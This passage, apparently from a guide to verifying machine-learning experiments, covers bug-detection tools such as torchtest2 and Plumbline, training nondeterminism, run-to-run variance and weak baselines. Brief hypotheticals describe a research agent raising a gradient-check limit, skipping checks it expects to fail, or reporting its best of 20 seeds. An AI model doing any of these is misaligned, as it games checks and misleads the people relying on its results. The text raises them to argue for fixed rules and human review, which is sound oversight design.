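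Another check looks at the loss before training. An untrained classifier with C classes has no reason to prefer one of them, so it should give each a probability of about 1/C. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

expected initial loss = −ln(1/C) = ln C

The expected starting loss, ln C, is about 2.3 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000. A much higher starting loss means that the model begins confident in wrong answers. torchtest2 only gives a warning for this, because some standard models with ten classes start with a loss of two to six times ln C.

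A third check compares the model's trainable weights with the optimizer's list of weights to update. Researchers often replace the last layer of an existing model to suit a new task. If they create the optimizer before replacing the layer, the optimizer keeps the old layer on its list and never trains the new one. The other layers can still adapt, so the loss may fall anyway.

The fourth example is a check that every input affects the output. Language models often receive a mask that marks which positions are padding. torchtest2 found three models in Hugging Face's library that ignored the mask, so padding could change their predictions.

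Gwardys first tested the tool on 103 models and fixed the problems this revealed. He then froze the code, inserted 2,561 bugs of 15 kinds into 191 models from families not used in the first test, and ran the tool on them. A tool got credit for a bug only if it failed the damaged model and passed the healthy version. Gwardys compared the tool with others, including the original torchtest library and a monitor that watches the loss, gradients and weights over 100 training steps. He also tested the common advice to check that a model can memorize one batch.

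| Injected bug | torchtest2 | Original torchtest | Training monitor | Memorizing one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 kinds | 78% | 40% | 48% | 22% |
| The optimizer lacks the last layer | 94% | 76% | 87% | 2% |
| Half of an input never reaches the model | 98% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Examples in a batch get mixed | 61% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Starting weights are ten times too large | 16% | 3% | 29% | 0% |
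| Dropout stays on during testing | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a model during training and should normally stop during testing. torchtest2 warned about this bug in 70% of cases, but a warning doesn't count as a detection here. Memorizing a batch is a poor test for most of these bugs because a damaged model can often still memorize a few examples.

On its first run, torchtest2 flagged 11 of the 191 healthy models. Over three runs with different random seeds it flagged 14, and Gwardys examined each one. Eight of the reports were correct, although some described behaviour that the developers had intended. Five were false alarms, and one was caused by the way Gwardys had shrunk the model for the test.

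### Injected bugs and real ones

The results on real bugs are much less impressive, because most of the silent errors in the two collections Gwardys used were not of kinds that torchtest2 checks for. Gwardys took 28 PyTorch cases from a published collection of reproduced Stack Overflow bugs. Of these, 13 crashed the program, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent. Only three of the nine were of kinds that torchtest2 checks for, as were three of the 18 errors that Jiang and colleagues had released from their TrainCheck tests. Gwardys could reproduce five of these errors, and torchtest2 flagged all five.

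The share of silent errors that a tool catches is a product of two numbers:

share caught = share within reach × share of those that it detects

If torchtest2 detected every error within its reach, it would catch 3 of the 9 silent Stack Overflow errors (33%) and 3 of TrainCheck's 18 (17%). At its 78% detection rate for injected bugs, it would catch 26% and 13%. A test with injected bugs measures only the detection rate, not the share of real errors within the tool's reach. Gwardys put every bug in the model, the optimizer or the loss, which the tool checks, and listed in advance which checks should catch each kind.

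The choice of bugs also affects how torchtest2 compares with its rivals. It led the training monitor by 94% to 87% on missing optimizer entries and by 61% to 2% on mixed batches, but lost on oversized starting weights. Its 30-point lead in the full test is an average over the mix of bugs Gwardys chose to inject, and nobody knows how closely that mix matches real mistakes.

Injected bugs are still useful for testing whether a check works at all and how often it raises false alarms, but measuring how many errors a tool would prevent in practice requires bugs collected without the tool in mind. Such collections leave out errors that nobody noticed, but a tool that does well on injected bugs and can't catch most of the collected ones leaves a lot unchecked.

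The silent Stack Overflow bugs that torchtest2 cannot detect are very relevant to research. One program shuffled the inputs and labels separately, so most examples got the wrong label. Another calculated its accuracy incorrectly. If a research agent reports that its code passed all 18 checks, a reader learns something about the model but very little about the data or the reported score.

### Plumbline compares each part with a reference

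Plumbline covers more of the process. Amazon built it to test whether a training framework handles a newly released model correctly before teams start long runs. For each part of training, it uses a reference that doesn't come from the code under test, such as the model's official files or an independent implementation.

Most of the comparisons are exact. Plumbline passes every row of its sample datasets through the framework's data pipeline and checks that the result is identical to that of the official text format and tokenizer, the program that divides text into the units a model reads. Before loading a model, it fills every weight with an invalid number, so any weight the loading code skips is easy to spot. To test how the framework saves a finished model, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero. This should change nothing, so the saved weights must match the originals bit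 for bit.

Gradients can't match exactly because of rounding and small differences between runs. Plumbline therefore computes a relative error for each component of the model, such as its attention layers:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Here g is the framework's gradient and g_ref is the gradient from the reference implementation, which runs on a CPU at higher precision. The component fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

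F₁ and F₂ are noise floors. F₁ is the relative error between two runs of the framework with nothing changed, and F₂ is the error between a low-precision and a high-precision run of the reference. If F₁ is 0.002 and F₂ is 0.01, the limit is 0.04, so a component with an error of 0.03 passes and one with an error of 0.05 fails.

This rule can miss a fault in a small part of a large component. In the DeepSeek case from the previous section, some normalization weights received eight times their correct gradient. For those weights alone, s would be 7. If their correct gradient were only 0.5% as long as the whole component's gradient, s for the component would be about 7 × 0.005 = 0.035, just under the limit in this example.

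The factor of 4 also leaves little margin. In tests of three models on three frameworks, healthy runs had errors of up to 3.44 times the larger noise floor, and runs that failed because of a known defect had errors of at least 4.35 times that floor. The second figure counts only runs that failed, so it doesn't show how many weaker defects the rule misses.

In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent.

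| What found the problem first | All problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on data, loading, saving and weight updates | 26 | 23 |
| Checks on the gradients of one step | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Checks on whole training runs | 21 | 1 |

Comparisons with a reference were thus the first checks to find 29 of the 32 silent problems, partly because some of them run before the longer training runs begin. A stronger result is that at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that later passed the whole-run checks, which test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end.

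In one silent case, the loss for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the marker at the end of each reply, so the model wasn't trained on when to stop. In another, the optimizer stored weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A typical update at the run's learning rate was around 0.000005, so adding it to a weight near 0.02 and rounding would leave the weight unchanged. *Plumbline* reports that 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same, while the loss looked normal.

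### Expert weights that were transposed

The clearest example of a misleading loss involves gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts in each of its mixture-of-experts layers. When one framework loaded the model, it transposed a weight matrix in every expert, swapping its rows and columns. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 3), but its transpose gives (1, 2). The matrices were square, so their transposes had the right shape and the program raised no error.

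With the weights loaded correctly, training started at a loss of 1.48, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 23%. With the transposed weights, it started at 17.08, a probability of about 1 in 26 million. This is far worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 200,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.2 by the ln C rule.

The loss still fell during training, because gradient descent can improve a model from almost any starting point. The run also passed Plumbline's whole-run checks, which test for stability rather than the value of the loss. An AI agent found the fault by reading the loading code, and the gradient check confirmed it.

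Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have spotted the problem immediately, so the loss is useful if there is a number to compare it with. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, recommend running the model through two independent programs before training and comparing the losses, which takes only minutes. They trained a small language model on medical questions with PyTorch and with a separate framework they had written. Once both programs were correct, the losses before training agreed to six decimal places.

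The comparison exposed 17 faults, five of which stopped the program. The most harmful fault was a silent one in which one program formatted the text in a generic chat layout instead of the model's own, raising the loss on held-out text by 0.15. Two arithmetic bugs changed that loss by only 0.0003. After the repairs, the two programs' losses differed by 0.134% on average during training. Tran and Dang used a single random seed, so they couldn't tell whether that gap was larger than the normal difference between two runs of the same program.

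### An agent that cannot change the rules

A coding agent operates Plumbline. The agent reads the official release and the framework's documentation, chooses which settings to test and in what order, and runs the checks. When a check fails, it proposes a cause and looks for the test that could rule that cause out with the least effort. Each version of the system has fixed rules for whether a result passes, so the agent doesn't decide this. A comparison that can't be completed counts as inconclusive, not as a pass.

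A human reviewer approves the agent's plan and decides on critical changes, such as a repair that would alter what a check measures. When the agent reports a problem, a second agent reconstructs the finding from the raw records, and the reviewer confirms it. Diagnoses can also lead to new checks. If the reviewer accepts a new check, it goes into the next version, which re-evaluates the stored results.

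This separation would be even more useful in research, where an agent may be testing its own method. An agent that could edit the limit might raise it from 4 to 5 if its gradients differed from the reference by 4.35 times the noise floor.

Fixed rules don't stop an agent from leaving out a check it expects to fail. Plumbline's reviewer can notice that a check is missing from the plan. For a research agent without a reviewer, the separate checking program suggested earlier would also have to report any required check that didn't run. Amazon plans to automate more of Plumbline and to have the agent propose and test new checks. If the agent also approved those checks, it would again be setting the standard for its own work.

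### When no trusted reference exists

Plumbline gives a verdict only where it has a trusted reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no implementation in Hugging Face's library when Amazon tested it, so the gradient check gave no verdict on its layers. *Plumbline* considers two substitutes. The model's official inference code could check its outputs but not its gradients, since inference doesn't compute any. Comparing different settings of the same framework would cover the gradients, but a bug in the shared code would affect both sides of the comparison. TTrace has this weakness when its single-GPU program uses the same model code as the version it is testing. Plumbline can have it too, because some frameworks run the Hugging Face code that serves as the reference.

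A researcher who invents a new type of layer has no official version to compare it with, but she can still check the code around it. If her method should become identical to the baseline when one setting is zero, she can set it to zero, train both for one step, and check that their gradients match within the noise. This would catch many mistakes in the shared parts of the program. To check the new layer itself, she would need a second implementation, preferably by someone who has read her description of the method but not her code.

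## Why identical training runs differ, and how to test for it

A gradient check like Plumbline's has to allow for noise, because training the same model twice on the same data with the same code usually produces two different models. Their scores also differ, often by as much as the improvements papers report. To decide which differences deserve attention, a researcher has to know where the variation comes from and how large it is in her own experiment.

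### Sources of variation

Some of the randomness is deliberate. A training program starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. It often crops or flips images at random to vary the training data (data augmentation). These choices come from random number generators, so fixing the seeds makes them the same in every run. The remaining sources are side effects of making programs fast, and fixing the seeds doesn't remove them.

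| Source | What differs between runs | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers that training starts from | Fix the seed |
| Data order | Which examples form each batch | Fix the seed |
| Augmentation and dropout | Which random changes the program makes | Fix the seeds |
| Parallel data loading | Which loading process finishes first | Use a single process |
| Choice of kernel | Which version of an operation the library picks | Allow only deterministic versions |
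| Parallel addition | The order in which GPU threads add up their results | Use kernels with a fixed order |
| Hardware and library versions | How the chip divides and rounds the calculation | Rerun on the same GPU model and versions |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes how libraries time several kernels when they first need an operation and keep the fastest. The timings can vary slightly between runs, so the next run may use a different kernel.

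Different kernels can give different results because computers round numbers, so the order of a sum matters. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in 32-bit arithmetic:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

Near 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding a millionth changes nothing. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the millionth is kept. When a GPU computes a gradient, many groups of threads may add their parts to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order in which they finish changes from run to run, so the rounding changes too.

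### How a tiny difference grows

The immediate effect is very small. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation. To see what such a difference can do, they trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10. They fixed every source of variation and changed only one weight, by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

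After one epoch, a full pass through the training data, the two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three, then narrowed. After 500 epochs the models scored 90.0% and 90.12%, about equally good, but they were still different models. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so a difference in the weights changes the next update, which changes the weights further. The effect needs at least one hidden layer, since linear models with the same tiny change stayed almost identical throughout training.

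Summers and Dinneen also varied one source at a time while holding the others fixed, with 100 runs for each.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU library only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| One weight, by the smallest amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |
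| All sources except the single-weight change | 0.26 | 10.7% |

If the first four sources had independent effects that added up, their variances would add too, and the combined standard deviation would be

√(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.47

The measured value is 0.26. Any one source of randomness is enough to make training runs diverge, and further sources add little, so removing three of the four would barely reduce the spread. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) had earlier compared 50 runs with the same seed and 50 with different seeds, and found that GPU noise alone produced 74–87% as much spread as all the sources together. Eliminating GPU noise would not have cut the spread by 74–87%, because the remaining sources would still have made the runs diverge.

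Results from other experiments differ on which source of variation matters most. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026), a blog post about a small language model, trained seven extra models and found that the initial weights mattered quite a lot and randomness during training very little. Seven runs are few, but the difference may be real. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment and found that the result depends on how long training lasts.

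### How much scores vary

Pham and colleagues trained six image models 16 times each under many combinations of library versions. For four of the models, the table shows the largest gap they found between the best and worst of 16 runs.

| Model and data | Gap with default settings (points) | Gap with all seeds fixed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST digits | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet5, MNIST digits | 90.4 | 1.2 |
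| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Fixing the seeds helped the small LeNet models a lot. With default settings, four of the 16 LeNet5 runs had failed to learn the task. For the two larger models, fixing the seeds made almost no difference. The 2.9-point gap in the last row, from 77.3% to 80.2%, became the study's best-known figure, but it comes from the most variable of 11 library combinations. The least variable had a gap of 1.6 points. With fixed seeds, the largest standard deviation for the model in that row was 0.7 points.

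Even so, such gaps can reverse a conclusion. Over 16 runs with fixed seeds, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%, so a researcher who trained each model once could have reported that ResNet38 was a point better.

In a survey by Pham and colleagues of 901 people who had worked on deep learning projects, 83.8% either believed that runs with fixed seeds would give identical results or weren't sure. Only about 5% of those invited replied. The researchers also examined 225 conference papers that trained and tested models, most of them from 2019, and found that only 19.5% used repeated runs. Practice may have improved since then.

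*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared training runs on different kinds of hardware. With all seeds fixed, the accuracy of a ResNet18 model on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.17 points on one type of GPU, 0.24 on a second and 0.28 on a third. The standard deviation was zero on Google's TPUs, which are designed to be deterministic. Each figure comes from ten runs, so it could easily be off by a quarter, and the ranking of the GPUs is uncertain.

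### The case that the spread is mostly harmless

Jordan argues that most of this variation comes from luck with particular test images, not from differences in how good the models are. He trained the same model 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

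Some test images are close to coin flips. One of them was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%, and success on one was almost independent of success on the other. The total therefore varies like the number of heads in a series of tosses. For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a simple approximation:

standard deviation of accuracy ≈ √(error rate / (2 × number of test examples))

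The formula is less exact when there are more classes, but it fits the earlier studies well. Summers and Dinneen's model had an error rate of 10% on 10,000 images, for which the formula predicts a spread of 0.22 points, and they measured 0.21 to 0.26. Pham and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had an error rate of about 21% on only 2,500 test images, for which the formula predicts 0.65 points, and they measured 0.7. Most of the spread in both studies might disappear with a large enough test set.

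Results for single classes are even noisier. Pham and colleagues report that accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5% across runs with fixed seeds, but there were only 21 such pictures, so the gap is 11 images. Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy for older people in a dataset of celebrity photographs varied up to 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. Older people made up about 22% of the training images. If their share of the test images was similar, the smaller sample alone would roughly double the variation, which would explain only part of the effect.

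Jordan also found cases where the models themselves differ. When he trained for only four epochs instead of 64, the estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data was 0.52 points. For BERT-large, a language model that he fine-tuned 1,000 times on a small dataset, it was 2.08 points. It was also several times higher than normal when he trained models on photographs and tested them on sketches. Research experiments often involve short training, small datasets or test data that differ from the training data.

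Where Jordan's argument does apply, searching for a lucky seed is pointless, and he adds that one run per configuration may be enough. That is reasonable for someone who only needs a good model, but not for someone measuring a small difference between two methods, because chance in the test set still affects each score.

### Language models that answer differently under load

A trained language model can also give inconsistent results, even when it always picks the most likely next token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs give outputs identical to the last bit when the inputs, hardware, software, number format and division across GPUs are the same. Results can still vary because an inference engine groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group influences which kernels it uses.

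In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on the SGLang engine, and its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. If each change were equally likely to gain or lose a correct answer, the score would typically move by about √33 ≈ 6 problems, or 0.4 percentage points. A researcher who evaluates her method when the server is quiet and the baseline when it is busy could see a gap of that size from the load alone. Splitting a model over a different number of GPUs can also change its outputs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this with kernels that always add numbers in the same tree-shaped order.

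An engine is batch-invariant if the answer to one request never depends on the other requests in its batch. SGLang and vLLM both have a mode that guarantees this by using a single conservative kernel for each operation. In tests by Xin and colleagues, these modes took roughly 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard settings. The slowdown can also affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests that ran at 931 tokens a second, but at only about 415 when one of them needed a deterministic answer.

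Detent keeps the fast kernels but prevents the group from affecting which ones are used. It does this by fixing the relevant settings before the service starts, based on the expected traffic. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings.

### Deterministic training and its cost

The slowdown from deterministic training used to vary widely. Zhuang and colleagues found that training deterministically added about 1% to the GPU time for MobileNet, a small image model, but took nearly 7.5 times as long as normal training for one network with large filters on an older GPU.

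For language models, the main obstacle to deterministic training is computing the gradient of the attention mechanism. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention, has a deterministic mode that makes groups of threads wait to add their results in a fixed order. According to Qiang and colleagues, this can cut the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. They rearranged the work to reduce the waiting, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before.

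*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the need to fix the order of addition. The program rounds each contribution to a multiple of a preset step size, then adds the results as whole numbers, which have the same total in any order. On one type of GPU, this was 1.05 times as fast as the fastest ordinary kernel. The method covers only one operation, and a training run is deterministic only if every operation is. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic kernels for all of a large language model's training and inference, with minimal loss of speed.

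Exact agreement is especially important in reinforcement learning, where an inference engine generates answers and a separate training program scores them. Xin and colleagues found that, with the standard settings, the two programs computed exactly the same probability for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. In one comparison, a training run with that mismatch collapsed, while a run with matching programs stayed stable.

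### Testing for determinism

The simplest test is to run the program twice with the same seeds and compare a hash of all the weights after 1, 10 and 100 steps. This is a short version of the ML Test Score's test for reproducible training. The first step at which the hashes differ helps locate the cause. The researcher should also change the seed for one run and confirm that the hashes differ, which would catch a script that always passes because it compares a file with itself.

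A rerun can be expected to match the original exactly only on the same kind of machine. PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces operations with deterministic versions and raises an error if none exists. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers only one PyTorch release on one platform. A mismatch on another GPU model is therefore not evidence that someone made up the result.

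A second test checks whether training can stop and restart correctly. The researcher trains for 200 steps without a break. She then starts again from the beginning, saves after 100 steps, restarts the program and trains for 100 more. Both runs should end with identical weights. The saved file has to include the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generators, as well as the weights. *Plumbline* describes a check that compares everything just after saving with everything just after loading, bit for bit. Training for another 100 steps also catches information that the program never saved.

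If either test fails, the researcher can turn on every control in the table at the start of this section, confirm that the hashes match, and then allow one source of variation at a time. Repeating the runs with only that source active, as Summers and Dinneen did, measures how much it affects the score.

A research agent should repeat the first test whenever it tries to speed up its own code. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) points out that systems in which AI writes GPU kernels usually check that the new kernel's output is numerically close to a reference. This check doesn't establish that the kernel's results stay identical when the batch changes.

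### Setting a tolerance from repeated runs

When exact equality isn't possible, the researcher can measure the noise and allow for it, as Plumbline and *TTrace* do when they check a single training step. For a final score, she can train the unchanged program k times and calculate the range in which one more run should fall 95% of the time:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the k scores, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose five runs score 79.1, 79.8, 78.9, 79.5 and 80.2. Their mean is 79.5, s is 0.52 and t is 2.78, so the range is 79.5 ± 1.6. With three runs, the range would extend about five standard deviations on either side of the mean.

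A fault that lowers the score by one point would usually pass this check. Comparing gradients after the first step is much stricter, because rounding differences have not had time to grow. The middle of training can be the worst time to compare scores. In Summers and Dinneen's example, the smallest possible change to one weight led to a ten-point difference in accuracy after three epochs.

### How many runs a claim needs

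Suppose a research agent trains its method and a baseline three times each and reports an average gain of 0.4 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of the difference is

0.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.41

The gain is about one standard error. If the method had no effect, a gain at least this large would appear about 16% of the time. To be significant at the usual 5% level in a t-test, the gain would have to be about 2.78 × 0.41 ≈ 1.1 points.

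Three runs each can't show that there is no gain either. If the true gain is 0.4 points, the test will detect it only about 12% of the time. When it does, the measured gain will usually be far larger than the true one, because smaller gains don't reach significance. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 / 0.4)² ≈ 25 runs

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

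Enlarging the test set may take fewer resources than 50 training runs. If the spread is mostly the kind of luck that Jordan describes, four times as many test examples would halve the standard deviation, and about seven runs of each method would be enough. Giving both methods the same seeds probably won't help much, because changing the method alters the course of training anyway.

### What an exact rerun proves

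A bit-identical rerun shows that the code and data produced the reported number, which is worth knowing when an AI agent wrote the paper. It doesn't show that the effect is real. If the agent tried 20 seeds and reported the best, that run would typically score about 0.9 points above the average in this example, and anyone with the same seed and set-up could reproduce it exactly. Rerunning with a new seed would usually give a lower score, but it wouldn't expose a fault that recurs in every run, such as training on some of the test examples.

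## Reproducing published baseline numbers

A fault that recurs in every run is especially damaging when it affects only the baseline, because the new method then wins every time. A researcher can check for such a fault by running the baseline in the same code as the new method and comparing its score with the published figure. If the baseline falls well short, she should find out why before concluding that the new method is better.

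Suppose she trains both methods three times, and the average accuracy is 81% for hers and 76% for the baseline. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the previous section's example, a 5-point gain is about 12 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. But the paper that introduced the baseline reports 80% on the same test set. In its appendix, she finds that its authors trained for 30 epochs, while her script stops after 10. With 30 epochs the baseline reaches 79%, and with the paper's learning rate it reaches 80%. The claimed gain therefore had two parts:

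81 − 76 = (81 − 80) + (80 − 76) = 1 + 4

Four of the five points came from the weak baseline. The remaining point is slightly below the 1.1 points needed for significance with three runs of each method.

### How a baseline becomes weak

Researchers often spend weeks tuning their own method but run the baseline with its default settings, which may have been chosen for other data. They may also train the baseline for less time to save money, or use an old version of its code after a better one has been released. The ML Test Score includes tests for whether a team has tuned its model and whether a simpler model does as well, but the second test is easy to pass if the simpler model is poorly tuned.

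A faulty evaluation script can also favour one method, even when it scores both. Suppose the answer to a maths problem is 1/2, and the script accepts only an exact text match. It will reject a baseline's answer of 0.5. If the new method was trained using the same script's scores, it may have learned to write fractions, which would raise its score even if it is no better at maths.

Several other settings affect language models' scores. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that models trained to follow instructions scored lower when the researchers left out the chat format used in their training. Scores also fell when a limit on output length cut answers off.

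### Earlier audits

Weak baselines have misled several fields. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2018) compared three network designs after tuning each one automatically on a large scale. The LSTM, a design from 1997, beat the two newer ones.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat those simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

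In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim tested about a dozen methods that teach a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but some had given the new method a stronger underlying network than the old one. When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network and tuning procedure for every method on three image datasets, they found that the improvements over time were marginal at best.

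McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses neural networks to solve fluid-flow equations. They found 76 articles that claimed to be faster or use less computation than a standard solver, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. For a fair comparison, they require both methods to have equal accuracy or equal running time, since a standard solver also runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. They also require the standard solver to be an efficient one for that equation.

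McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. One neural method went from about 1,000 times faster than the baseline to seven times faster, and another from about 1,000 times faster to ten times slower. They mostly picked highly cited articles on simpler problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. Across the review, articles with strong baselines tended to claim smaller gains, so an unusually large gain is a good reason to check the baseline first.

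### Reinforcement learning for language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers questions and training makes the answers that earn a reward more likely. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed to improve reasoning this way, some using random rewards or no external reward. Most of the papers reported a score before reinforcement learning that was well below the score from the model's official release or standardized tests. In quite a few cases, the model's score after reinforcement learning was lower than its properly measured score before it.

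*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It gave the model's score before training as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model. Against that baseline, the gain is only about 6 points.

However, this subtraction uses scores from two different evaluation set-ups. The original gain would stand if the better set-up also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, but most of it would disappear if training had mainly taught the model to present its answers correctly. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without running the trained models themselves, so their audit gives good reason to doubt the claims but doesn't refute them.

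Hochlehnert and colleagues did run the models, using the same software and hardware for all five and settings suited to each. Prabhu worked on both audits, so they aren't independent. The table shows the models' results on two years of AIME, an American maths competition with 30 problems a year. The last four models were trained from the first with further reinforcement learning. Each figure is an average over ten runs, with the standard deviation.

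| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests. In the rerun, Open-RS2's gain on AIME 2024 was 2.6 points, with a standard error of

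√(4.8²/10 + 7.7²/10) ≈ 2.9

DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points, more than three standard errors, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it was the only one of these models to improve robustly across the tests. They write that FastCuRL's gains didn't carry over significantly to the 2025 problems. That may be too harsh, because the table shows a gain of 4.7 points with a standard error of 2.0.

Reinforcement learning also worked on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. One method, Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, but the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%. A paper that compared Oat-Zero only with the base model would report a real gain but omit the stronger baseline.

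### Retuning the standard optimizer

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for training language models, and many papers have claimed that a new one is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives against it. They measured speed by the amount of text needed to reach the same loss:

speedup = text AdamW needs / text the new optimizer needs

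Several of the earlier papers ran AdamW with settings from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A new optimizer that was twice as fast as untuned AdamW might therefore be no faster than tuned AdamW.

The researchers began tuning each optimizer with settings close to those in its own paper. They varied one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For larger models and longer runs, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale.

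After this tuning, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion weights. Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Giving every optimizer identical settings would not have been fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Stopping training early can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers sometimes reversed towards the end.

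### Baselines in research by agents

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave four coding agents 12 hours each to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Before any agent started, the researchers tried to reproduce every baseline. Fourteen results matched the published numbers within the normal variation between runs, and the other six did not.

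| Benchmark | Published | Reproduced | Difference in set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarbonGlobe (error, so lower is better) | 0.571 | 0.604 | The paper used the test set to choose its final model |
| DART-Eval | 0.515 | 0.544 | The paper trained only a small set of added weights |
| GEO-Bench-2 | 43.10 | 45.90 | The release had no training code, so the researchers wrote some |
| GTPBD | 57.16 | 69.87 | The released test set lacks images from five countries |
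| LITHOS | 43.20 | 42.20 | The reproduction used one split of the data instead of two |
| MassSpecGym | 14.64 | 16.14 | The reproduction chose its final model by a different measure |

GTPBD, which concerns farm terraces in aerial images, shows why the baseline has to run in the same code and on the same data. The best agent scored 73.68, which is 16.5 points above the paper's figure. By that comparison, the unchanged baseline also gains 12.7 points, because the countries missing from the data have the most difficult terrain. Zhong and colleagues measured the agents against the reproduced figure, which gives a gain of 3.8 points.

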